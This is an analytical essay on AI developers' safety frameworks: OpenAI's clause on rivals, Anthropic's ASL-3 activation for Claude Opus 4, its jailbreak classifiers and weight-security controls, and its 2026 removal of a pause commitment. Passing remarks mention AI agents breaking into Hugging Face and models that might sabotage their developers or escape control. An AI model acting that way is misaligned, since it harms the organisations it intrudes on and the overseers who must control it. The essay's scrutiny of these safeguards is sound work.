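The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or somebody he designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision, and can act without waiting for its recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Most of this structure dates from 2023, although the board's role has shrunk slightly. Under the first version, the chief executive had to consult the board on appointments to the group, and the board was to receive documents without having to ask. OpenAI dropped both provisions.

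Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted the framework's provisions by how strongly they bind the company. They concluded that it requests some safety measures but requires none. They argue partly that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", an objection that applies to any voluntary policy. Their stronger argument is that the chief executive can reject any recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so only the board can stop him from lowering a standard.

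### Why persuasion went

In 2023, OpenAI's first example of the framework in action was a model rated high for persuasion, meaning it could sway people as effectively as "a country-wide change agent". A model rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because the framework covers only severe harms, and the company decided that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria. It also argued that many of these risks needed society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would rely instead on its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

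Experts disagreed about this. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that fights AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that it was a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. An AI safety researcher who spoke to them anonymously thought it was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies lowering the priority of a risk just as AI systems seemed to be getting closer to posing it.

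OpenAI's argument works for scams and ordinary propaganda, which the company can look for by monitoring how people use its products, but much less well for the old critical level. OpenAI had described a model with that ability as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", and by the time monitoring detected such use, the damage might be hard to undo. The company could have kept the critical threshold and dropped the lower ones.

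OpenAI has since brought back "harmful manipulation" in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and EU law. But OpenAI calls its approach to the risk "exploratory", sets no capability levels for it, and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

### The clause on rivals, step by step

OpenAI's first framework made no allowance for what rivals did, but such allowances were common by October 2025. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of thirteen organisations with published frameworks, including Anthropic, referred in some way to comparing their risks with those of competitors' models.

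OpenAI reasons that a rival's dangerous model could raise the risk to the world and so limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability in some area without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only after taking four steps.

OpenAI must first "rigorously" confirm that this has happened. Developers struggle to measure even their own models, and Williams and colleagues point out that a rival may exaggerate its model's abilities or keep some of its safeguards secret. OpenAI doesn't say what evidence would be enough.

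OpenAI must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly. This should deter it more than Karnofsky's escape clause would, since that clause requires no announcement. It is still a much easier admission than the one METR's version requires, because OpenAI would be telling the public that its decision added no meaningful risk. Making the adjustment may also weaken OpenAI's position in court. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company would find it harder to argue that a harm was unforeseeable if it had recognised the risk, protected against it and then weakened the protection.

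The next condition is that lowering the safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". For misuse, this is true only if criminals already know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that all three will usually be true. The condition is even less likely to be met for loss of control. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, adding a second equally risky model raises the chance that at least one escapes to nearly 2 percent.

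Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and share information to support that claim. If the rival has almost no safeguards, this condition requires very little of OpenAI. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it would restore its safeguards if the rival later strengthened its safeguards.

### Testing the clause on a rival's release

A promise with a stated exception may be more honest than one the company would break under pressure, and it may also last longer. Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model with High biological capability, and anyone can remove its safeguards. OpenAI has an equally capable model with strict limits on biology questions, which frustrate legitimate researchers. Those limits prevent less harm once a terrorist can download the rival's model. The clause allows OpenAI to relax them openly and leave its cybersecurity rules as they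 were. Without it, OpenAI would have to keep the limits, quietly ignore its framework, or rewrite it, as Google did with its pledge on weapons. A rival that expected OpenAI to relax its limits would also have less to gain from being reckless.

The online commentary takes roughly this view. It welcomes the clause because the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. However, it doubts that OpenAI would stay more protective than the rival, and considers the framework too weak to constrain the company much in any case.

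The same release can support the opposite view, that the clause, like Google DeepMind's comparisons with rivals, lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Running the rival's model might take expensive hardware and some skill, while anyone can open ChatGPT. If OpenAI relaxes its limits, people who could never have used the rival's model can get similar help from ChatGPT. Other developers could then point to the same rival and relax their own limits. If they all had a clause like OpenAI's and obeyed it, they could all end up just above the rival's level, though none could sink to it. Small increases in risk could also add up, since ten adjustments that each raised the total by 3 percent would raise it by about a third.

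Critics mostly made this second argument. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". Neither man is quoted on the four conditions, which the article did not list. Williams and colleagues take the conditions into account but are still worried. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

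The case for the clause is strongest when a rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall them. A rival that offers its model only through its own service can fix or withdraw it within days, so OpenAI would do better to wait. For self-improvement, OpenAI has little reason to relax its safeguards when a rival is reckless, because they still reduce the chance of losing control of its own model. OpenAI could have limited the clause to misuse of models whose weights are public, but it applied the clause to every area it tracks.

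### Whether OpenAI has invoked it

There is no public report of OpenAI invoking the clause. Since it would have to announce any adjustment, it has probably never done so.

However, OpenAI can take rivals into account without invoking the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other developers' models and any public evidence of those models' safeguards. The group could accept weaker safeguards on that basis and treat the decision as an ordinary judgement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but may summarise or redact it, so outsiders might not learn how much a rival's model influenced the decision.

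The *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no clause on rivals. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so it is unclear whether the company could use that framework's clause on rivals to relax a safeguard that both documents cover. OpenAI may change or drop the clause in the rewrite that Constantin reported in August 2026, without ever having used it.

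## Anthropic's first triggered threshold, May 2025

Unlike OpenAI with its clause on rivals, Anthropic has had to act on its main commitment. On 22 May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. It had outlined those safeguards 20 months before and applied them without being sure the model was dangerous enough to need them. It had also changed its policy twice that spring, the second time eight days before the release.

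### What version 1.0 promised

Anthropic (2023) based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set precautions for handling dangerous pathogens. Its models at the time needed only ASL-2 safeguards. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate independently.

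Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build a model but could not yet meet the safety requirements for it. *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to start to matter within "the next year or two", and that forecast proved accurate.

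Anthropic would test its models every three months and whenever their effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in technique) grew fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute below the level of real concern. A model that just missed the trigger in one round could then grow fourfold before the next and still be below that level.

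Anthropic thought that any definition of ASL-4 written in 2023 would soon be out of date, so it committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Elsewhere in the policy, it promised more specifically to define the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model, so it would always know what signs of danger to look for next.

### The shortfalls of the first year

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced version 1.0 of its policy with version 2.0 and reported how well it had followed the old one. Its page of policy updates still lists the shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It had also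 replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although on one reading the policy required an update.

Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. The three days hardly matter, but the missing techniques are more worrying, because a test that doesn't bring out a model's full capabilities understates the danger, and that error benefits the company. Anthropic also admitted that its methods could not predict a buffer with any confidence, so in 2023 it had promised something it did not know how to measure. Outsiders would probably not have learned about most of this if the company had not disclosed it.

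Version 2.0 lengthened the testing interval to six months and dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had made teams focus on testing often rather than thoroughly. That is plausible, though doubling the interval was more than a three-day delay called for. The company also decided that the early signs of autonomy it had listed in 2023 did not require ASL-3 and should instead prompt further testing.

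A pause in training also became less likely. Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to stop training if a model triggered the tests before the safeguards were ready. Version 2.0 lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance. If those measures are not enough, Anthropic must withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it must not train an equally capable model until its security is good enough.

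But version 2.0 also made one rule stricter. A model could now need ASL-3 without failing a particular test. Anthropic had to make the case that the model was far enough below the threshold, and if it couldn't, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic warned in a footnote that there might be a long period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk, and Claude Opus 4 was released during that period.

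### What happened to the promise about ASL-4

Version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, set out capabilities that would require safeguards beyond ASL-3. One was the ability to substantially help a moderately well-funded state weapons programme. Anthropic expected a model with this ability to need ASL-4 safeguards, but left describing them to a future update.

In the same version, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's evaluations by the time it developed models at the level below. In the changelog at the end of the policy, it argued that capabilities do not fall naturally into levels, and that it made more sense to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In its summary on the updates page, Anthropic called the changes minor and mentioned the new promise, but not the one it replaced.

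After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, critics said the company had broken its promise. Its defenders replied that the policy included the ASL-4 thresholds and that the company had tested the model against them. Both sides were right, because Anthropic had originally promised to settle the evaluations as well as the thresholds before training. When the model came out, the company still described its ASL-4 work on weapons as preliminary, and one of its three ASL-4 biology tests had no clear pass mark.

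Anthropic gave up the promise less than two months before it would have applied. This probably made little difference to Claude Opus 4, which was well below ASL-4 on the tests Anthropic did run. It mattered more for later models. The ASL-4 safeguards were still not clearly defined when version 3.0 removed the pause commitment in February 2026.

### What the tests showed

Anthropic had expected to reach the threshold. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below it to be released under ASL-2, but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it then decided to apply ASL-3 to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that this was necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it wanted to start improving them through use.

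A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compares this help with what people could do using the tools available in 2023. Because that date is fixed, a model cannot pass as safe merely because the previous year's model was nearly as capable.

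Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the most direct test, a trial with human participants. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25 percent and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, 2.53 times as much. Every participant still made critical mistakes.

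Anthropic had decided that an increase of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that an increase of 5 times would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4 was just below the 2.8 limit. It would have exceeded that limit if the internet group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, and Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points either way on both averages. Even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high as the internet group's, short of the 5 times that Anthropic associated with significant risk, so this trial could not have shown that any model was clearly over the threshold.

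The other biology tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above it, but so was Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

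Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte also questioned the model over three days. They found substantially more risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, although the model still made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration assessed nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish those results.

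All of this evidence is indirect, since writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. Anthropic acknowledged this and was unsure how far the results would translate into real attacks. Still, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under ASL-2. That decision is harder to defend because Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 64 percent on the virology tasks, too high for those tests to rule out the danger, although it produced an increase of only 1.7 times in the human trial. Anthropic relied on the evidence as a whole and on Sonnet 4 being clearly weaker than Opus 4. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made both decisions, after one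 internal team had tested the models and another had criticised its report.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* presents the company's treatment of Claude Opus 4 as a choice to err on the side of caution. That fairly describes the early decision to prepare, but by the time of the release Anthropic had less choice than this suggests. Its policy required ASL-3 for any model it had not shown to be far enough below the threshold, so releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-2 would have violated it.

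### The safeguards

The ASL-3 deployment standard requires Anthropic to make its models robust against persistent attempts at misuse. The company focused on universal jailbreaks, which reliably get a model to answer many kinds of harmful questions. It reasoned that someone building a weapon would need help with many steps over a long time, so it did not try to stop the model from giving single facts that anyone can look up.

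The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' messages and Claude's replies and block dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Slower, more thorough monitoring looks for anything the classifiers miss. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and aims to strengthen the classifiers against each new one within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need can get exemptions.

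To protect the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Another control, which Anthropic called preliminary, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out at the limited speed, which gives the company a chance to notice.

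Anthropic said the classifiers needed "only moderate" extra computing power and that it expected them to block legitimate requests only within a narrow range of traffic, but its report on the safeguards gives no number for either. It did say that 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent its policy had anticipated. On a broad set of plainly harmful requests, the safeguards raised the share of harmless responses from 98.43 to 98.76 percent. They blocked every harmful answer to the biology questions in that set, but this result doesn't measure how often they block legitimate biology requests.

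### The change eight days before

The ASL-3 security standard covers theft of model weights by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. Version 2.0 excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2, Anthropic excluded all "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as people who have access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covers employees without such access, who are the least able to steal the weights.

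Critics charged that Anthropic had weakened its security standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. They pointed out that the company had not said what counts as a system that processes weights or how many employees could get access to one, so the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff. Hackers also often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not secure against its own staff may not be secure against hackers either. The requirement for a second person's approval partly addresses this risk.

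The critics also suspected that Anthropic had already broken its rule. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out the danger. Anthropic had little reason to change the old standard if its security already met it, so it may have been in breach until 14 May. One possible innocent explanation is that the company was using temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep. Nobody outside the company can tell which is true.

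Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" to a footnote. It argued that the main biological danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than a theft. It also argued that relatively few employees could steal the weights. The same standard applies to models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, and with those models Anthropic was more worried about sabotage by the model than about theft.

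The argument about biological weapons is reasonable as long as a thief keeps the weights private. If the thief posted them online, many people would have an unguarded model and Anthropic could not take it back. The argument about AI research is weaker, since a rival or a government could gain a great deal by stealing a model that speeds up that research. This wasn't yet an issue with Claude Opus 4, which was well short of the AI research threshold, but by February 2026 Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model had reached it.

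The timing is harder to explain than the reasoning. Anthropic could have made the same argument in October 2024, when it wrote the narrower exclusion, but it did so only when it was about to declare that it met the standard. When it announced the safeguards, it said it would keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats", so that part of its security was evidently unfinished. This suggests that Anthropic fitted the standard at least partly to the security it had, though it doesn't prove that the company was in breach.

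The policy allowed the change only if the board approved it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its mission. This requirement did not prevent Anthropic from making the revision at a convenient time. But the company also had to publish the new text with a record of the changes, and critics found the revision within days.

### What the earlier rule changed

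Without a rule, Anthropic could have made a reasonable case for releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-2, its ordinary safeguards. The human trial's result fell below the company's own threshold, every participant made critical mistakes, and the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on questions about biological weapons. With a finished product and such ambiguous results, a company deciding in May 2025 might easily have waited for clearer evidence before adding stronger safeguards. But Anthropic had already committed in its policy to counting unclear evidence against release under ASL-2.

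The rule also led Anthropic to prepare the safeguards in advance. In October 2024 it published a plan for access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring and a rapid response to jailbreaks, and all four were in place when it released Claude Opus 4. As in the earlier worked example, preparing early made the promise easier to keep.

Anthropic might have done all this anyway. It has always presented itself as a cautious company, and there is no way to test what it would have done without the policy. One critic of the insider change thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Anthropic's model to be over the threshold and had much weaker safeguards. If so, ordinary commercial judgement was not leading OpenAI and Google to take the same precautions, even though both had frameworks of their own. That is only one person's estimate, but it fits Karnofsky's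 account of how much the policy helped inside Anthropic.

The rule had the least effect where it would have been hardest to follow. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic did not delay Claude Opus 4 for lack of safeguards or pause any training, so the case is no evidence that it would have accepted a long delay. Anthropic also changed the two requirements it was not ready to meet, which covered ASL-4 evaluations and protection against its own insiders.

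## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment, February 2026

Anthropic kept its promise about ASL-3 largely because it had the safeguards ready when it needed them, but it had no comparable plan for the next level. On 24 February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer commits the company to pause when it cannot make a model safe enough.

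Anthropic had described the policy as a public promise not to build or release models able to cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, take this to imply that the company would stop if it could not provide those safeguards. The policy also had an escape clause that Anthropic could use if rivals acted recklessly. Version 2 required Anthropic, if it used the clause, to acknowledge the risk from AI systems, including its own, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 contains neither the promise nor the clause.

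Anthropic gave up its commitment to wait for stronger safeguards before building or releasing more dangerous models. It did not weaken any safeguard already in use, and it still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever its rivals do.

### The company's plans and its advice to the industry

For each dangerous capability, Anthropic now states what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and separately what every leading developer would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe reliably low.

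| A model that can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
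| Carry out sabotage, because people rely on it heavily and give it wide access | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors it | Argue strongly that the model will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test the model's alignment and publish the findings | Argue strongly that state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the model itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

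SL4 is the second-highest of five security levels that the research organisation RAND defines, and is meant to stop governments from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations in the first and third rows. For the last row, it says only that it expects to lead the industry and cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

Under the old policy, Anthropic started from demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. As Williams and Freund point out, it now starts from modest safeguards and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. They also noticed that the new policy dropped nuclear and radiological weapons without explanation, along with references to cyber operations. The old policy had only listed cyber operations as something to assess, but dropping them looks worse after OpenAI's agents broke into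 Hugging Face that July.

### Goals, reports and outside review

Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for removing the pause commitment. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which the company calls "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" rather than hard commitments. One goal was to develop methods of breaking its own safeguards that work better than the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting jailbreaks. Another was to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it.

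Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that goals like these can motivate people better than the old requirements did. He compares them to a 5K runner's goals, saying the runner will get a faster time by trying for a personal record than for a world record. Missing a goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews. He concedes that this is a weaker incentive than having to stop training models. His analogy addresses only motivation. The old promise was supposed to make people work harder on safeguards, but it also settled what would happen if they failed, which the Roadmap does not do.

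Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on all its publicly available models. The report must cover internal models too if they pose significant extra risk, including any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must estimate the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. Much of the old escape clause remains as a reporting duty. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the report must describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it.

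Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. For now, a model is highly capable if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and publish comments, including on whether the redactions were reasonable.

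Anthropic decides whether a model is that capable, so it could avoid a review it did not want. Karnofsky defends the high threshold by arguing that nobody has much experience with such reviews, and that an unreasonable reviewer could do Anthropic a lot of damage by criticising evidence the company cannot publish. He admits that the threshold should ideally be somewhat lower. Employees can read the unredacted reports and object, which makes it harder to hide a serious problem.

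### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic kept two narrow promises to delay, in an appendix about competitors. Both apply only to highly capable models.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

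In the other case, there is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument about its own model. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall efforts to reduce risk, and will delay if it has to. If a rival adopts an individual safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, the company will make a serious effort to do so but won't necessarily delay anything.

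The most likely situation falls between the two cases. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all within a few months of building a highly capable model, and one of the rivals is careless. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead and not all its competitors can show that they have contained the risk. Anthropic's remaining commitment roughly covers the cases in which, by the reasoning of the earlier worked example, delay has few drawbacks.

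The burden of proof also changed. Under version 2, uncertainty counted in favour of stronger safeguards. Under the appendix, Anthropic must delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, and companies keep much of that information secret. Karnofsky says this was deliberate, because a promise to pause without such evidence could force the company to do something very costly that nobody thought was a good idea. He describes the appendix as a signal of intentions and thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both "pretty low".

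### Anthropic's verdict on its own policy

When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it listed four goals it had set for the original policy and judged that two had been met. The policy had pushed the company to build better safeguards, and ASL-3 had proved feasible at a reasonable cost. It had also encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, which California, New York and the EU went on to require developers to publish.

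Third, Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments that the danger was real. It saw a little of this, but much less than it had wanted. Finally, it had expected that the most demanding safeguards might be beyond any single company, and had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time it needed them, but they weren't.

This assessment seems fair, though the second success is more limited than it sounds. Karnofsky acknowledges that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. Lawmakers adopted the duty to publish a framework but left out the commitment to pause, on which the original policy's strength depended.

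Karnofsky is also less confident than Anthropic in the company's security work. He thinks ASL-3 led Anthropic to put a lot of effort into a few prominent measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave its systems, and perhaps to neglect many smaller improvements. Some staff had believed the standard was meant to stop even skilled employees with access from stealing the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. His account gives some support to the critics who suspected in May 2025 that Anthropic had changed its insider rule because it could not meet the old one.

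### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic's argument has four steps:

- Tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold, so reaching one does little to persuade anybody else to act.
- Governments have not made rivals take the same precautions.
- One company may be unable to put the higher safeguards in place by itself.
- If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may become less safe.

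It concludes that a company should not promise in advance to stop alone.

There is good evidence that the thresholds are ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it finished.

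The threshold for automating AI research raised a similar problem. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was getting harder and relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

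Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. The timing resembles that of the change to the insider rule, but the evidence for an innocent explanation is stronger here. Karnofsky had been pressing for a rewrite since February 2025, and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said many staff had been able to read drafts for at least three months.

Ambiguity is still a weak reason for dropping the pause, because version 2 already required Anthropic to assume the worst in ambiguous cases, and the company did so successfully with Claude Opus 4. Ambiguity does make it harder to convince outsiders, as Anthropic argues. But the company has also tied its remaining promises to a threshold that may be even harder to measure, since there is no agreed way to tell whether a model has doubled the pace of AI progress.

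The claim about governments is true of the US federal government, where Anthropic says competitiveness and economic growth have displaced safety as priorities. But this isn't new, and Karnofsky says the weak prospects for regulation were already apparent and did not prompt the rewrite. Anthropic is also prominent enough to have some influence over what governments do. One reader replied that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had often dismissed a pause in his essays, and could help create the missing political support by saying that a pause is possible and desirable.

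Williams and Freund make a milder version of this point. They argue that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for strong rules. Anthropic's later efforts have had a mixed reception. In October 2026, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz examined a leaked draft of an AI bill that Anthropic had written. He thought the bill would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

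Anthropic argues that a company may be unable to implement the higher safeguards alone, and quotes RAND's view that SL5, RAND's top security level, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because Anthropic's own recommendations call for security near SL4, one level lower. Williams and Freund equate SL4 with the old policy's ASL-4 security standard.

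Karnofsky gives a better argument. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He sees no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed hackers by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's models so tightly that the effect would be similar. But a pause was what the old policy prescribed when safeguards were not ready. His argument shows that the promise had become very burdensome to keep, but not that keeping it was impossible.

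So the case depends mostly on the last step, the claim that stopping alone would do more harm than good. Anthropic says the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful rivals continue, has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. He expects a pause to make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors raise money and hire. He also thinks a company that seems likely to win a race can argue more credibly for calling it off.

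Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have spurred others to act. Neither side has much evidence, because no leading developer had tried it. The argument that rivals would carry on regardless is also strongest for a company that is behind, since the market changes little without it. By early 2026 Anthropic was arguably in front, so its pause would have removed one of the most capable models from the market, and each additional risky model increases the danger of losing control of AI.

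Anthropic also had a great deal of money at stake in the question it was judging. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was astonished that readers had written so much about the decision without mentioning how rich Anthropic's leaders would become when the company went public. This financial stake doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want someone else to check it.

Anthropic could have kept the promise until it became too burdensome and then used the escape clause. Williams and Freund object that this would have tempted Anthropic to claim it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Karnofsky was more worried that nobody would react. If Anthropic invoked the clause without compelling proof of danger, other developers would learn that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He also thought staff could not work towards the Roadmap's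 achievable goals and the old policy's unachievable ones at the same time. These are good reasons for revising the policy early, but weaker reasons for removing the duty to appeal publicly for regulation, which Anthropic could have kept.

### What Anthropic had promised

Many people had understood the old policy as a firm promise to pause. Karnofsky says that Anthropic could always revise it, and that his own case for such policies always relied on regulation and allowed for escape clauses. METR's original proposal partly supports him, since it presented the policies as a first step that concerned companies could take themselves. But he accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and says the company is responsible for that.

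Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, writes in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to a mast. They said this when he complained that the company was breaking an earlier, vaguer promise not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. They told him that the policy was a real commitment and that he should hold them to it. He exempts Karnofsky, whose remarks to him he says were consistent.

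Some readers thought even that was too generous, because Karnofsky's 2024 primer says developers will delay "if needed", with no condition about rivals in that sentence. Others pointed out that the primer later recommends an escape clause.

In a written exchange in 2023, a critic complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment to pause and called the criticism lazy. After version 3.0 came out, he said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. If so, at least one senior employee thought they might bind the company.

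Drake Thomas accepted more blame than most of his colleagues. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than now seems sensible. He considers that poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism. But he says no version of the policy made clear what a "commitment" was or what breaking one would mean.

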